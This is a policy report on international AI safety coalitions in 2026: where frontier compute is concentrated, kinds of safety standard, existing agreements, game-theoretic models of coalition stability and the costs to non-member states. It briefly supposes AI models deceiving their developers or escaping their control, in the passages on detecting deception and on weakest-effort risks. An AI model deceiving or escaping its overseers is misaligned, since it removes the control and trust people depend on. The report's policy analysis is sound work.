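# International coalitions on AI safety standards and the position of non-participating states

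## Which states build frontier AI, what a safety standard is, and which agreements exist

An international coalition on AI safety standards is a group of states that agree on rules for how developers must test, secure, document or limit the most capable AI models. The agreement may be a treaty or a much looser arrangement. Governments began to negotiate in earnest in 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit. By December 2026 they had at least seven arrangements that touch on the subject, some with overlapping members and some in competition with each other.

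Very few countries host developers of the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models. These countries are frontier AI states, and their laws apply directly to the developers. A non-participant is a state outside a given coalition, either by choice or because it wasn't invited. People in non-participant states use many of the same models, so a rule that a few governments agree on can determine how safe those models are for countries that had no say in it.

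### The states that host frontier developers

The usual measure of concentration in AI is computing capacity, or compute, which comes from the specialised chips that developers use to train and run their models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the University of Oxford's AI governance group, attributes about 75% of the world's AI compute to the United States, 15% to China and 5% to the European Union. Its chart measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power, and shows 1,079,000 for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other six G7 countries combined.

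Other bodies have repeated these shares, which makes them look better established than they are. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI gave shares of 75% and 15% for the 500 largest AI supercomputers. That is probably the same measurement. The Oxford memo cites a dataset of large chip clusters from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, and the shares in it describe May 2025. The dataset also covers only a sample of the world's AI compute. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) puts the total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and the machines in the Oxford chart come to less than a tenth of that. Capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year, which explains some but not most of the gap.

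A newer estimate, published in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* in October 2026, uses a different method, tracing chips through customs records and production data. By this estimate, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share may still be rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter citing the same work second-hand, puts it at 60 to 63% of new compute in 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

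China's share of the world's AI compute is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, but excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, roughly a third of China's total AI compute. China's share is therefore probably 5 to 15%, depending on what is counted.

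A chip's location also does not determine who controls it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that companies rent out many of these systems through cloud services, so a developer in one country can train on machines in another. But ownership, like location, is concentrated in the United States. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

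The most important question for a coalition is whose law reaches the developers, and the count of models is more direct evidence of this than the count of chips. La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos* reports that Stanford's researchers listed 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. "Notable" is a looser category than "frontier". Dror Poleg calculates from Epoch AI's database that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models.

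Two states clearly build frontier AI, and a few others are borderline cases. Google DeepMind is based in London, so Britain has legal jurisdiction over part of one frontier developer. France hosts Mistral, whose models Abecassis and colleagues describe as below the frontier but comparable to it. Taiwan has no frontier developer, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A coalition that wanted to act through chip supply would therefore need different members from one that wanted to act through developers.

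### Four kinds of safety standard

People use "safety standard" to mean at least four different things, and governments that agree on one may still disagree widely on the others.

A test method is a procedure for finding out what a model can do, for example whether it can help an amateur make a biological weapon. AI safety institutes, which are government bodies, do much of the work of testing advanced models and developing test methods. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and the code of practice that fills in the details asks for an outside evaluator. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, describes two exceptions, one for models that resemble a model that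 already counts as safe and one for developers that cannot find qualified experts.

A risk threshold is the point at which duties begin, or beyond which a risk stops being acceptable. The thresholds that are easiest to write into law use training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual arithmetic steps in training. The EU's heaviest duties start at 10²⁵ FLOPs. California's law, S.B. 53, starts at 10²⁶ and also requires that the developer earn at least $500 million a year. Using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, CSIS counts three models above 10²⁶ and around fifteen between the two thresholds. Lowering a threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would therefore raise the number of models above it from three to about eighteen, counting only models whose training compute outsiders can estimate. The EU's AI Office can also designate a model below its threshold as posing systemic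 risk, which brings it under the same duties.

Management processes are routines that a developer has to run and document. For example, S.B. 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and keep up to date a safety framework that explains which severe harms the company looks for, how it assesses them and what it does about them.

Reporting duties require developers to tell an authority when something has gone wrong. The EU code sets the deadline by the kind of harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, rights, property or the environment. California allows fifteen days, or 24 hours if people face an imminent threat of death or serious injury.

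How much of this do existing laws share? CSIS compared nine texts, all from before July 2026: six bills from American states (California, New York and others, which are not states in the sense of this subject), the EU code, the commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024, and a proposal from the developer Anthropic. Four duties appear throughout. Developers must

- adopt a safety framework,
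- assess the risks of each model,
- take measures against those risks, and
- publish the framework, though they may redact it.

Nearly all nine texts also call for security against theft of the model, and many require incident reports.

All four shared duties are management processes, which are the easiest kind to agree on because each developer decides the content for itself. There is less agreement on specific numbers and methods. Mandatory outside evaluation was removed from both the California and New York bills before they became law, while Illinois kept it. The American bills cover only a short list of catastrophes, such as chemical or biological weapons and serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits with little human control. Most also include loss of control over the AI itself. Their thresholds are 50 or 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage. The EU rules treat a single death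 as a serious incident, and their list of risks also includes large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

The shared duties seem better described as an Atlantic baseline than as the emerging global baseline CSIS calls them. The comparison includes no Chinese law, and CSIS traces the agreement between the American and European texts to a small circle of companies, academics and campaign groups who worked on both at the same time, with voices from the Global South "conspicuously absent".

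The American half of it also does not commit the federal government. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give federal agencies up to 30 days' access to a model before its release, and Tanner and colleagues note that the order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. As of that summer, an American negotiator could therefore point to strict rules in California but no federal equivalent.

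### Binding agreements, non-binding agreements and comity

A treaty binds a state under international law once the treaty has entered into force and the state has ratified it, meaning that it has confirmed its consent through its own domestic procedure. A state that breaks the treaty commits a legal wrong against the other parties, even if no court can act on the breach. A non-binding agreement records what governments intend to do but creates no legal duty, so a government that breaks it faces political consequences at most.

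Some non-binding agreements are signed declarations and some are barely agreements on paper at all. In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, or so the American Treasury secretary told a broadcaster; VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks mentions it. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

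A binding agreement can still have loose terms. China's new World AI Cooperation Organization is based on a treaty, but Anna Sytnik observes in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, that the treaty leaves disputes to consultation and provides no compulsory arbitration. A non-binding arrangement can specify which office contacts which, and how fast.

Competition authorities have long used comity, the non-binding practice of giving weight to another state's laws and interests. It takes two forms.

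Under positive comity, a state harmed by conduct in another state asks that other state to act against the conduct under its own law. The state receiving the request considers it but need not act on it.

Under negative comity, a state considers another state's interests when deciding whether and how to enforce its own law, but it remains free to enforce it.

Suppose criminals use a Californian developer's model to shut down hospitals in Kenya. Kenya would be requesting positive comity if it asked the American authorities to investigate the developer under American law. It would be exercising negative comity if it narrowed its own case against the developer because an American investigation was already under way.

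### The arrangements in December 2026

| Arrangement | Members | Legal status | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the AI safety institutes' joint body, which took this name in December 2025) | Ten founders in 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US | Non-binding | Joint testing and shared test methods |
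| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, with the EU | Non-binding, with a voluntary code for developers | Risk management and public reporting by developers |
| US-China dialogue | The US and China | Parallel government statements, no treaty | Risks and benefits of AI; a channel for incidents |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 signatories by August 2026, per Sytnik | Treaty, with ratifications still under way | Civilian AI: cooperation, training, coordination of standards |
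| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Signatories include the EU, the UK and the US | Treaty; binds the states that ratify it, once in force | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories in June 2026, per Tanner and colleagues | Non-binding declaration | Supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN member states | Forum under a General Assembly resolution, non-binding | Discussion of AI governance |

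It is unclear whether the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is in force. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) records its signing in Shanghai on 16 July, and La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports that China was the first to ratify it. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November 2026 as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement, so the date may apply only to Russia. The Council of Europe convention needs five ratifications before it binds anybody, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and a signature alone does not count.

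The agreements vary as much in activity as in legal status. The G7 updated its reporting framework for developers in May 2026, but the leaders' texts from their June summit did not mention the Hiroshima process. The UN Global Dialogue first met in July 2026 and has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

The United States and China both belong to only two of the seven, the UN Global Dialogue and their own bilateral dialogue, and both are forums for discussion. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as saying that the bilateral dialogue exists "to exchange views on risks and benefits". It is also to have an incident channel for each government to warn the other of serious AI incidents, and the American side has named testing practices as a topic, as Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports. None of the seven yet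 commits both frontier AI states to a test method, a threshold, a management process or a reporting deadline. The groups that do work on these include the United States but not China.

### Three questions for any coalition

A coalition of two governments could cover nearly all frontier AI development, but those two are the least likely to trust each other. Each additional member adds another view on what the rules should be. A coalition can invite its members or adopt open accession, under which any state that meets published conditions may join.

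An agreement that makes models safer may benefit everybody who uses them, but it can also serve its members at the expense of others. The sign of this is an exclusion cost, meaning something a non-participant loses because it is outside the agreement, such as access to chips, models or markets.

A state outside a coalition may become an adherent, applying the regime's rules and receiving some of its benefits without full membership. It may also obtain mutual recognition, an agreement to accept each other's test results or certificates without repeating the tests. Many states cannot run the tests, so mutual recognition does not help them.

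## Choosing the members: how many states are needed and who gains

How many states a coalition needs depends on what it is trying to achieve. One good laboratory can develop a test method for everyone, but keeping dangerous models away from criminals requires the cooperation of every state that hosts such models. Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly for pollution, and their models of treaties apply to AI with some changes.

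### Which parts of AI safety are public goods

A public good, such as a stable climate, is non-rival (using it leaves no less for others) and non-excludable (nobody can stop others from using it). A club good, such as a satellite network, is also non-rival, but its owner can withhold it.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) shows that AI safety includes several kinds of goods. A low risk of an AI catastrophe is a public good, since a safer model in California also protects people in Kenya. Knowledge of how to test a model is non-rival, but its owner can keep it secret, so it becomes a public good only when it is published. The computers, money and specialists that testing requires are private goods.

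A group of Chinese and Western scientists declared in Venice in 2024 that states should recognise AI safety as a global public good. Gardels reprints their statement in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The term "public good" describes the safety they wanted better than it describes what goes into producing that safety.

Public goods tend to be scarce because whoever provides them gets only part of the benefit. A developer that delays a model for more testing bears the whole burden of the delay, but the whole world shares the benefit. Governments are also tempted to leave the effort to others, which economists call free-riding.

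With AI, governments have a further reason to hold back, because some safety work also makes models more capable and they may not want a rival to have it. Blomquist and colleagues list work that states can share without much danger, such as testing protocols, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms. Research on alignment, meaning how to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend, is harder to separate from research on capability.

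They also warn that the phrase "global public good" can obscure who is responsible. If everyone is responsible for safety, the few companies and states that create most of the risk may contribute less than their share. In climate negotiations, developing countries similarly objected to uniform duties for a problem that richer countries had mostly caused.

### Total effort, best effort and weakest effort

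In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that public goods differ in how individual contributions combine. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, later applied the distinction to global problems. If each state *i* makes an effort *xᵢ*, the amount of the good that everybody receives may be

- the sum of all the *xᵢ* (total effort),
- the largest *xᵢ* (best effort), or
- the smallest *xᵢ* (weakest effort).

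The value of safety research depends mostly on the best single effort. Once someone has published a reliable way to detect deception in a model, a second discovery adds little. A single rich state may pay for all of the research because its own benefit covers the cost. Other states then need access to the result, but they don't have to join the coalition to get it.

Preventing the theft or careless release of a dangerous model depends on the weakest effort. If one company loses a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon, good security at every other company doesn't undo the harm. The same is true if a model escapes its developer's control. A coalition against these risks needs to include every state that hosts such a model, and richer members may have to pay for the precautions of poorer ones.

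That list of states is short for now, but it will probably grow because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, as Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note in *International Agreements on AI Safety*.

Total effort describes competitive pressure between developers, since each one that slows down eases the pressure on the rest. It also describes incident data, because every report adds to what all governments know. AI-assisted fraud is a mixed case, because each developer that blocks criminals reduces fraud, but some of those criminals will move to a laxer developer.

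Blomquist and colleagues class joint work on assessment standards as total effort, partly because developers might otherwise move to places with lighter rules. It seems better to consider the task in two parts, because one competent group can write a good standard, but keeping developers from moving to avoid it depends on the most permissive state that could host them.

### A ten-state example

No world government can force a state to join a treaty or stay in one. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, therefore asked which agreements would hold without outside enforcement. An agreement is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Barrett concluded that such agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource. The worked example here uses a simpler version of the model, from Barrett (1998), *A Theory of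 International Cooperation*, with illustrative numbers.

In this example, ten identical states each have developers they could restrain. A state that does so loses 3.5, but every state, including that one, gains 1. A state that acts alone therefore has a net loss of 2.5, even though the ten states together gain 6.5. Without an agreement, no state restrains its developers and every state gets 0.

Suppose *k* states form a coalition and choose what is best for them jointly. If they restrain their developers, each member gets *k* − 3.5 and each outsider gets *k*. Members gain from restraint only if *k* is greater than 3.5, so the coalition needs at least four states.

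The coalition also stops growing at four members. Each member nets 0.5. If one left, the other three would get −0.5 each by continuing, so they would stop, and the state that left would get 0. No member therefore gains by leaving. Each outsider gets 4 and would get only 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 by joining, so none joins.

A coalition of more than four states is unstable. With five members, each nets 1.5, but a member that leaves gets 4 because the remaining four still find restraint worthwhile. They could threaten to abandon restraint if anybody left, but each would lose 0.5 by carrying out the threat, so nobody would believe it. Coalitions of fewer than four do nothing, but they grow to four because Barrett assumes that a state joins if joining leaves it no worse off.

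The world total is 4 × 0.5 + 6 × 4 = 26. If all ten states took part, the total would be 10 × 6.5 = 65.

In general, the stable size is the smallest whole number above *c*/*d*, where *c* is the cost of restraint and *d* is the benefit each state gets from one state's restraint. This leads to Barrett's discouraging result that large agreements hold together when there is little to gain from them. Suppose there are ten states and *d* is 1. If restraint cost 9.5, all ten would join, but the total gain would be only 5. If it cost 1.5, the stable coalition would have two members and produce a total gain of 17, while full cooperation would produce 85.

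### Adding an exclusion cost

Suppose the coalition, once it is working, can impose an exclusion cost on each outsider, with no benefit to the members. The effect of this cost on the world depends on whether outsiders can join.

With open accession, if there are already *k* members, an outsider gets *k* + 1 − 3.5 if it joins and *k* minus the exclusion cost if it doesn't. Joining is therefore better whenever the exclusion cost is above 2.5. If the exclusion cost is 3, all ten states join, so none of them incurs it, and their total payoff is 65.

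If outsiders cannot join, the same loss changes nobody's behaviour. The four members still restrain their developers, the six outsiders still don't, and each outsider is 3 worse off.

| Case | Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | World total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement, no exclusion cost | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| Exclusion cost 3, open accession | 10 | 6.5 | – | 65 |
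| Exclusion cost 3, closed | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 8 |
| Exclusion cost 5, closed | 4 | 0.5 | −1 | −4 |

In the last row, the world would be better off with no agreement, but the members still net 0.5 each and have no reason to notice. The agreement makes outsiders worse off once the exclusion cost passes 4, and the world total turns negative at about 4.3. A coalition's benefit to its members is therefore poor evidence that it benefits anyone else.

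The founders in this example would also do much better by opening the coalition to other states, since each would get 6.5 instead of 0.5. A government that keeps a coalition closed must have a reason that the example leaves out. It may gain from the exclusion itself, for instance by holding back a competitor, or it may believe that the states outside would add nothing or would not keep their word.

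### Nordhaus's climate clubs

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) contains the best-known real proposal of this kind. Members would agree on a minimum carbon price, say $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, and put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the club. Any country could avoid the tariff by adopting the carbon price.

Without the tariff, his model gives much the same result as Barrett's. Stable coalitions of identical countries have two or three members no matter how many countries there are. Ten identical countries would form five pairs, and the average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient level. Larger groups fail because each new member pushes the agreed price further above what any country would choose on its own, which makes leaving more attractive.

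Nordhaus then modelled 15 regions with realistic trade and emissions. He found that a fairly low tariff would bring most of them into the coalition if the target carbon price was no higher than $50 per ton. With a 2% tariff, the United States would lose about $10 billion a year if it were the only region outside. That penalty is roughly the right size, since the country's extra emissions would do about $16 billion of damage to others.

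Unlike the exclusion cost in the ten-state example, his tariff benefits the countries that levy it, which makes the threat believable. But he estimates that the United States would gain $23 billion a year as the club's only member, charging the tariff on everyone else's goods. A state that can profit that much from a penalty has less reason to care whether others join.

The obvious penalty in AI is to withhold chips or models, but the exporting state's own companies then lose sales. Nordhaus says a successful club must be able to exclude non-members at little cost to its members, and AI probably meets this condition less well than trade does. His plan also relies on new trade law that would forbid penalized states from retaliating, and he says governments shouldn't use the method for every worthy cause.

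### What the example leaves out

The most serious omission is that most states have no frontier developers to restrain. Suppose only two of the ten states host them, and each host's restraint gives every state 2 because each host now accounts for more of the risk. Restraint still costs a host 3.5, so a host that acts alone loses 1.5. If both act, each gains 0.5, the other eight states gain 4 each, and the total gain is 33, the maximum.

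This two-state agreement is self-enforcing, because if either host left, the other would stop too. In Barrett's model, two players can always cooperate. Here, imposing an exclusion cost of 3 on each of the other eight states would reduce the total from 33 to 9 without making any model safer. Open accession would prevent this loss only if states without developers could meet the conditions.

In this version, the eight can still influence the hosts by paying them. If each host's restraint were worth only 1.5 to every state, each host would lose 0.5 by acting and so wouldn't act. The other eight would gain 24 between them if the hosts did act, so they could afford to compensate them. Nordhaus warns that such payments make coalitions unstable, since any majority can propose a new division that leaves the minority with less. In his example, three countries share 300 equally until two of them agree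 to take 110 each and leave the third with 80.

The example also assumes that the benefit depends on the states' combined restraint. For a risk that depends on the weakest effort instead, suppose all ten states again host developers, and each gets 10 if all of them restrain those developers and 0 otherwise. With full membership each state nets 6.5, and a state that left would get 0, so none wants to free-ride. But a state that restrains its developers while another secretly doesn't loses 3.5 and gains nothing, so a state that doubts the others may prefer not to take the chance.

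Finally, the example assumes that states can see what the others do and that each cares only about its own result. Neither assumption describes the United States and China. A training run is harder to observe than a coal plant, and a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival counts the rival's gain as a loss. These two states may therefore find it hard to agree, even though in theory agreement is easiest between two states.

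### Allies only, allies with China, or nearly everybody

In an early comparison of memberships, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) compares three groups that might write safety standards, with AI safety institutes doing much of the work. She rates each group on how fast it could respond to new technology, how legitimate others would find it, and how much expertise it would have.

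| Membership | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Standards it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration (the US and ten mostly allied members) | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds, testing, management processes |
| The US, perhaps with the other signatories, and China | Medium | Medium | High | Management processes, such as incident response plans |
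| Members of the international standards bodies' AI committee | Low | High | Low | Shared vocabulary, standards that let systems work together |

These are one researcher's judgements rather than measurements, but the reasoning mostly holds up. Allies agree faster because they already share views on risk and rights. Their institutes also have technical staff, whereas the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission is made up mostly of general standards bodies that rely on domestic industry for advice. That committee typically revises a standard every five years, which is very slow for AI.

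The global option also involves only a minority of states. In August 2024 the committee had 39 participating and 26 observing members, about a third of the world's states. The two organisations mostly charge for copies of their standards, and a government that cannot afford experts or documents gets little from a formally equal vote.

Fort gives shared methods for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as an example of a standard for the global group. This is hard to accept, because she rates that group's expertise as low and cites an American government plan that lists interpretability among the subjects needing more basic science first. Such a standard would fit better with the institutes.

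Which membership is enough depends partly on the kind of effort required. For best-effort goods such as test methods, allies can do the work and publish the results. For weakest-effort risks, a coalition of allies alone leaves a large gap because it excludes China, one of the two states that clearly build frontier AI. Adding China closes most of that gap. Near-universal membership matters most where the work has to happen everywhere, as in adopting common incident terms or preparing hospitals and power grids for AI-assisted attacks.

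Fort thinks governments can take more than one approach at once. Allies could write a standard quickly and then submit it to the international bodies, while the United States and China negotiate separately on matters that build trust. She suggests that China might refuse to join a group of American allies, in which case a bilateral arrangement would work better. The US-China dialogue is bilateral but doesn't produce standards.

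### The dispute over a coalition of democracies

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, proposed a narrower membership. According to *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for a group of democracies that would coordinate regulation, share advanced chips among trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access to them. Domestically, governments would have the power to block models that outside testers found too dangerous. Universal participation would come later.

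Starting with a small group of similar governments has considerable advantages. The members can agree on actual thresholds and exchange safety methods that they wouldn't show a rival. Restricting chips may also slow an adversary's developers, which would reduce a risk beyond the coalition's borders without the adversary's government having to agree to anything.

In a piece published by the Toda Peace Institute, Ryan objects that the risks don't stop at the coalition's borders. A biological weapon designed with a model's help threatens people regardless of their government's alliances. He argues that managing such risks takes verification and legitimacy, and that a closed group has trouble with both, because verification requires access to the places where the risks are and legitimacy requires giving the people who must follow the rules some part in writing them.

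His argument about verification is a strong case for including China but a weaker one for including every state, because few states host frontier developers. The argument for wider membership depends on legitimacy and on who gets hurt. Ryan points out that many developing countries have weak cyber defences and hospitals with little spare capacity, yet these countries appear in Amodei's plan only as possible recipients of benefits.

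The ten-state example supports Ryan on one point. The losses from exclusion can persuade a state to restrain its developers only if restraint would get it admitted. If a coalition admits states by their form of government, China can't avoid those losses by behaving more safely. Restrictions might still slow China down, but they give it no reason to cooperate.

The scientists who met in Venice proposed a different condition. According to Gardels, their statement suggests that states could make market access depend on compliance with global standards, and that an international body could bring safety authorities together. This would impose an exclusion cost but keep accession close to open. Chinese scientists signed the statement, though they were not speaking for their government.

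Ryan prefers a model based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which were built for rivals as well as friends. He wants a UN process on verification, seats for the most exposed states when testing and reporting standards are set, and a body beyond any one coalition with authority to certify or restrict the most dangerous systems. The treaty is less egalitarian than he makes it sound, because it recognises five nuclear-weapon states and bars all its other members from having such weapons. Broad participation can therefore coexist with very unequal rules.

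Ryan also addresses a difficulty with his position. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention after years of negotiation. He sees this as a reason to start designing verification early. It could equally be a reason to expect failure, since the obstacle was whether governments would accept inspectors, which more design time wouldn't necessarily change.

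### The case against safety treaties

Some critics think that the United States should sign no binding agreement with anybody. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that American leadership in AI is itself a safeguard, and that a treaty would put it at risk. They give several reasons:

- Limits on American developers would let rivals catch up or overtake them.
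- Countries can't agree on what "safe" or "aligned" means, and limits on models could restrict speech that the American constitution protects.
- Checking compliance would require deep access to models, data and code, which competing states and companies won't give.
- Authoritarian governments would break the rules, or use the negotiations to weaken international norms.

Their essay judges an agreement by whether it serves American interests. A state with no frontier developers is in a different position, because it loses little from restraint in the United States and China and may gain a great deal of protection. Parts of the essay are also out of date. It suggests that AI is unlikely to create new biological or chemical threats, but by mid-2026 the head of a leading American developer wanted governments to be able to block models over biological risk.

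The argument about falling behind is strongest against limits that one country adopts alone. A treaty can avoid this problem if, like the Council of Europe convention, it binds nobody until enough states have ratified it. Barrett interprets the minimum size in his model as this kind of threshold. The United States could sign an agreement that took effect only once China had ratified it too.

Disagreement about values is an obstacle to a treaty on the statements and views that models' output may contain. It matters much less for a rule that developers must secure their models against theft or report a serious accident. Governments with different political philosophies can still want warning of a dangerous incident.

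The critics have a better case on verification. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a large secret weapons programme in breach of it. Barrett's model is somewhat reassuring, because the worst a cheating member can do in it is act as if it had left. An agreement that deters states from leaving will therefore also deter them from cheating, but only if the other members can detect the cheating.

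Scholefield and colleagues' review of treaty proposals addresses the same issues as McBride and Thierer. Most proposals rely on training compute, which is easier to count than software because it requires physical chips from a concentrated supply chain. The proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOPs, at or below the level where the EU's heaviest duties begin. A lower threshold covers more of the dangerous models but gives inspectors many more sites to monitor.

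They propose a treaty under which an international network of safety institutes would audit models, security and management above a compute threshold and could pause development. The proposal has two notable weaknesses. The British institute has said that current tests can't certify a model as safe. And an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, in which case the United States would have to accept a Chinese institute's findings about a Chinese model, and China would have to accept an American institute's findings about an American one. McBride and Thierer's doubts about access apply fully in that case.

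They go too far in treating access as impossible. The British and American institutes jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the American government now has a voluntary scheme for access to models before release. But this is cooperation between allies and their own companies, and it doesn't show that rivals would allow such access.

Several researchers in the review favour strong rules but doubt that a treaty is feasible soon. They recommend non-binding declarations and closer work between existing bodies, and hope that binding agreements will follow. McBride and Thierer object to formal constraints but call dialogue between countries wise, so the two sides are closer on the next step than on the goal. A non-binding arrangement avoids the fight over ratification, but it doesn't show either government whether the other is keeping its promises.

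## Judging the effect on states outside: how members' rules reach them and what that has cost

A coalition's agreement creates no legal duties for non-participants. Members' rules still affect other states because those states want to sell to the members, buy their technology or use their banks. How much an outsider loses depends on which of these the rule restricts.

### Four channels

| Channel | Who decides | Who pays | What an outsider can refuse |
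|---|---|---|---|
| Product rules of a large market | That market's legislators and regulators | Companies that sell there, and sometimes their customers elsewhere | To sell there |
| Conditions on chips and models | Governments of the exporting states, and the companies that make the products | Buyers who lose access, and exporters who lose sales | The conditions, but only by going without the technology |
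| Formal standards bodies | National standards bodies | Whoever sends experts and buys the documents | The standard, until a regulator or customer requires it |
| Lists and certificates | The members of the body that draws up the list, or a large state's regulator | The listed state's banks, airlines and borrowers | Very little |

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, including developers based elsewhere. If a Californian company runs an extra evaluation for the EU and sells the same model in Kenya, the evaluation also protects its Kenyan users. Kenya gets this protection without paying for it, though it had no vote on the rule. Kenyan users don't benefit if the company applies the stricter safeguards only in Europe.

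A large market's rules can also serve its own companies. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri (2025) argues that governments use rules on AI, privacy and intellectual property to promote national interests, while companies try to capture the rules for themselves. He expects pressure to harmonise within clubs of countries with similar interests, although the stakes may push governments towards isolation instead.

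Companies that dislike the EU's rules can sell elsewhere, but states have almost nowhere else to buy advanced chips if they object to the conditions. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's controls. When the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, it needed help from only a few other producers.

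International standards are formally voluntary, but the World Trade Organization requires its members to base their technical regulations on relevant ones unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. A government may therefore have to justify departing from a standard it lacked the experts to help write.

Lists can be the most coercive of the four. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989, writes rules against money laundering and has about 40 members. In 2000 and 2001 it examined 47 countries and territories and put 23 of them on a public list of uncooperative jurisdictions. It had removed all of them by 2006, after they changed their laws and practices. No treaty obliged them to make these changes, but foreign banks treat a listed country as a risk. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 emerging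 and developing countries and estimated that being on the FATF's later "grey list" reduces capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. Listed countries often have other problems, so it is hard to be sure how much of the fall the listing caused.

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) give a more favourable explanation in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*: many non-members adopt FATF standards because they see them as in their own interests. The two explanations are hard to separate, since a country's interests include staying off the list.

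Civil aviation gives outsiders more say. Nearly every state belongs to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which writes the safety standards. ICAO audits countries but does not certify them, although Ho and colleagues describe states banning flights from countries without ICAO certification. National or regional regulators impose the bans. For example, the American regulator downgraded Mexico's aviation authority in May 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add new flights to the United States until September 2023. Mexico had no say in the rating, but it had a say in the standards behind it and a clear way to regain its earlier rating.

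### Who paid for the Basel accord

The Basel accord of 1988 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a rule is meant to improve safety or to gain a competitive advantage. It required international banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk, by the end of 1992. Capital absorbs a bank's losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Supervisors from twelve rich countries wrote the accord, and more than a hundred countries eventually adopted it.

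Kapstein's *Resolving the Regulator's Dilemma* (1989) treats the accord as a solution to a market failure. Regulators wanted safer banks, but if one country had raised its requirements alone, its banks would have lost business to foreign banks with less capital. A common minimum let regulators raise requirements together, much as members of the ten-state coalition do better by restraining their developers jointly.

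Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that the United States used the accord to shift costs onto foreign rivals. Their account runs as follows:

- After the debt crisis of 1982, the US Congress had to support a rescue that voters saw as a gift to the banks. It demanded stricter capital rules in return.
- Stricter rules at home would have put American banks at a disadvantage to Japanese banks, which held less capital and were growing fast.
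- In January 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a standard between themselves. Foreign banks faced the prospect of having to meet it in New York and London, the two most important financial centres.
- Japan and the other governments could no longer keep things as they were. They had to choose between a joint accord and possible exclusion.

A government that signs under these conditions may still be worse off than before the negotiations, so its signature doesn't show that the agreement benefits it.

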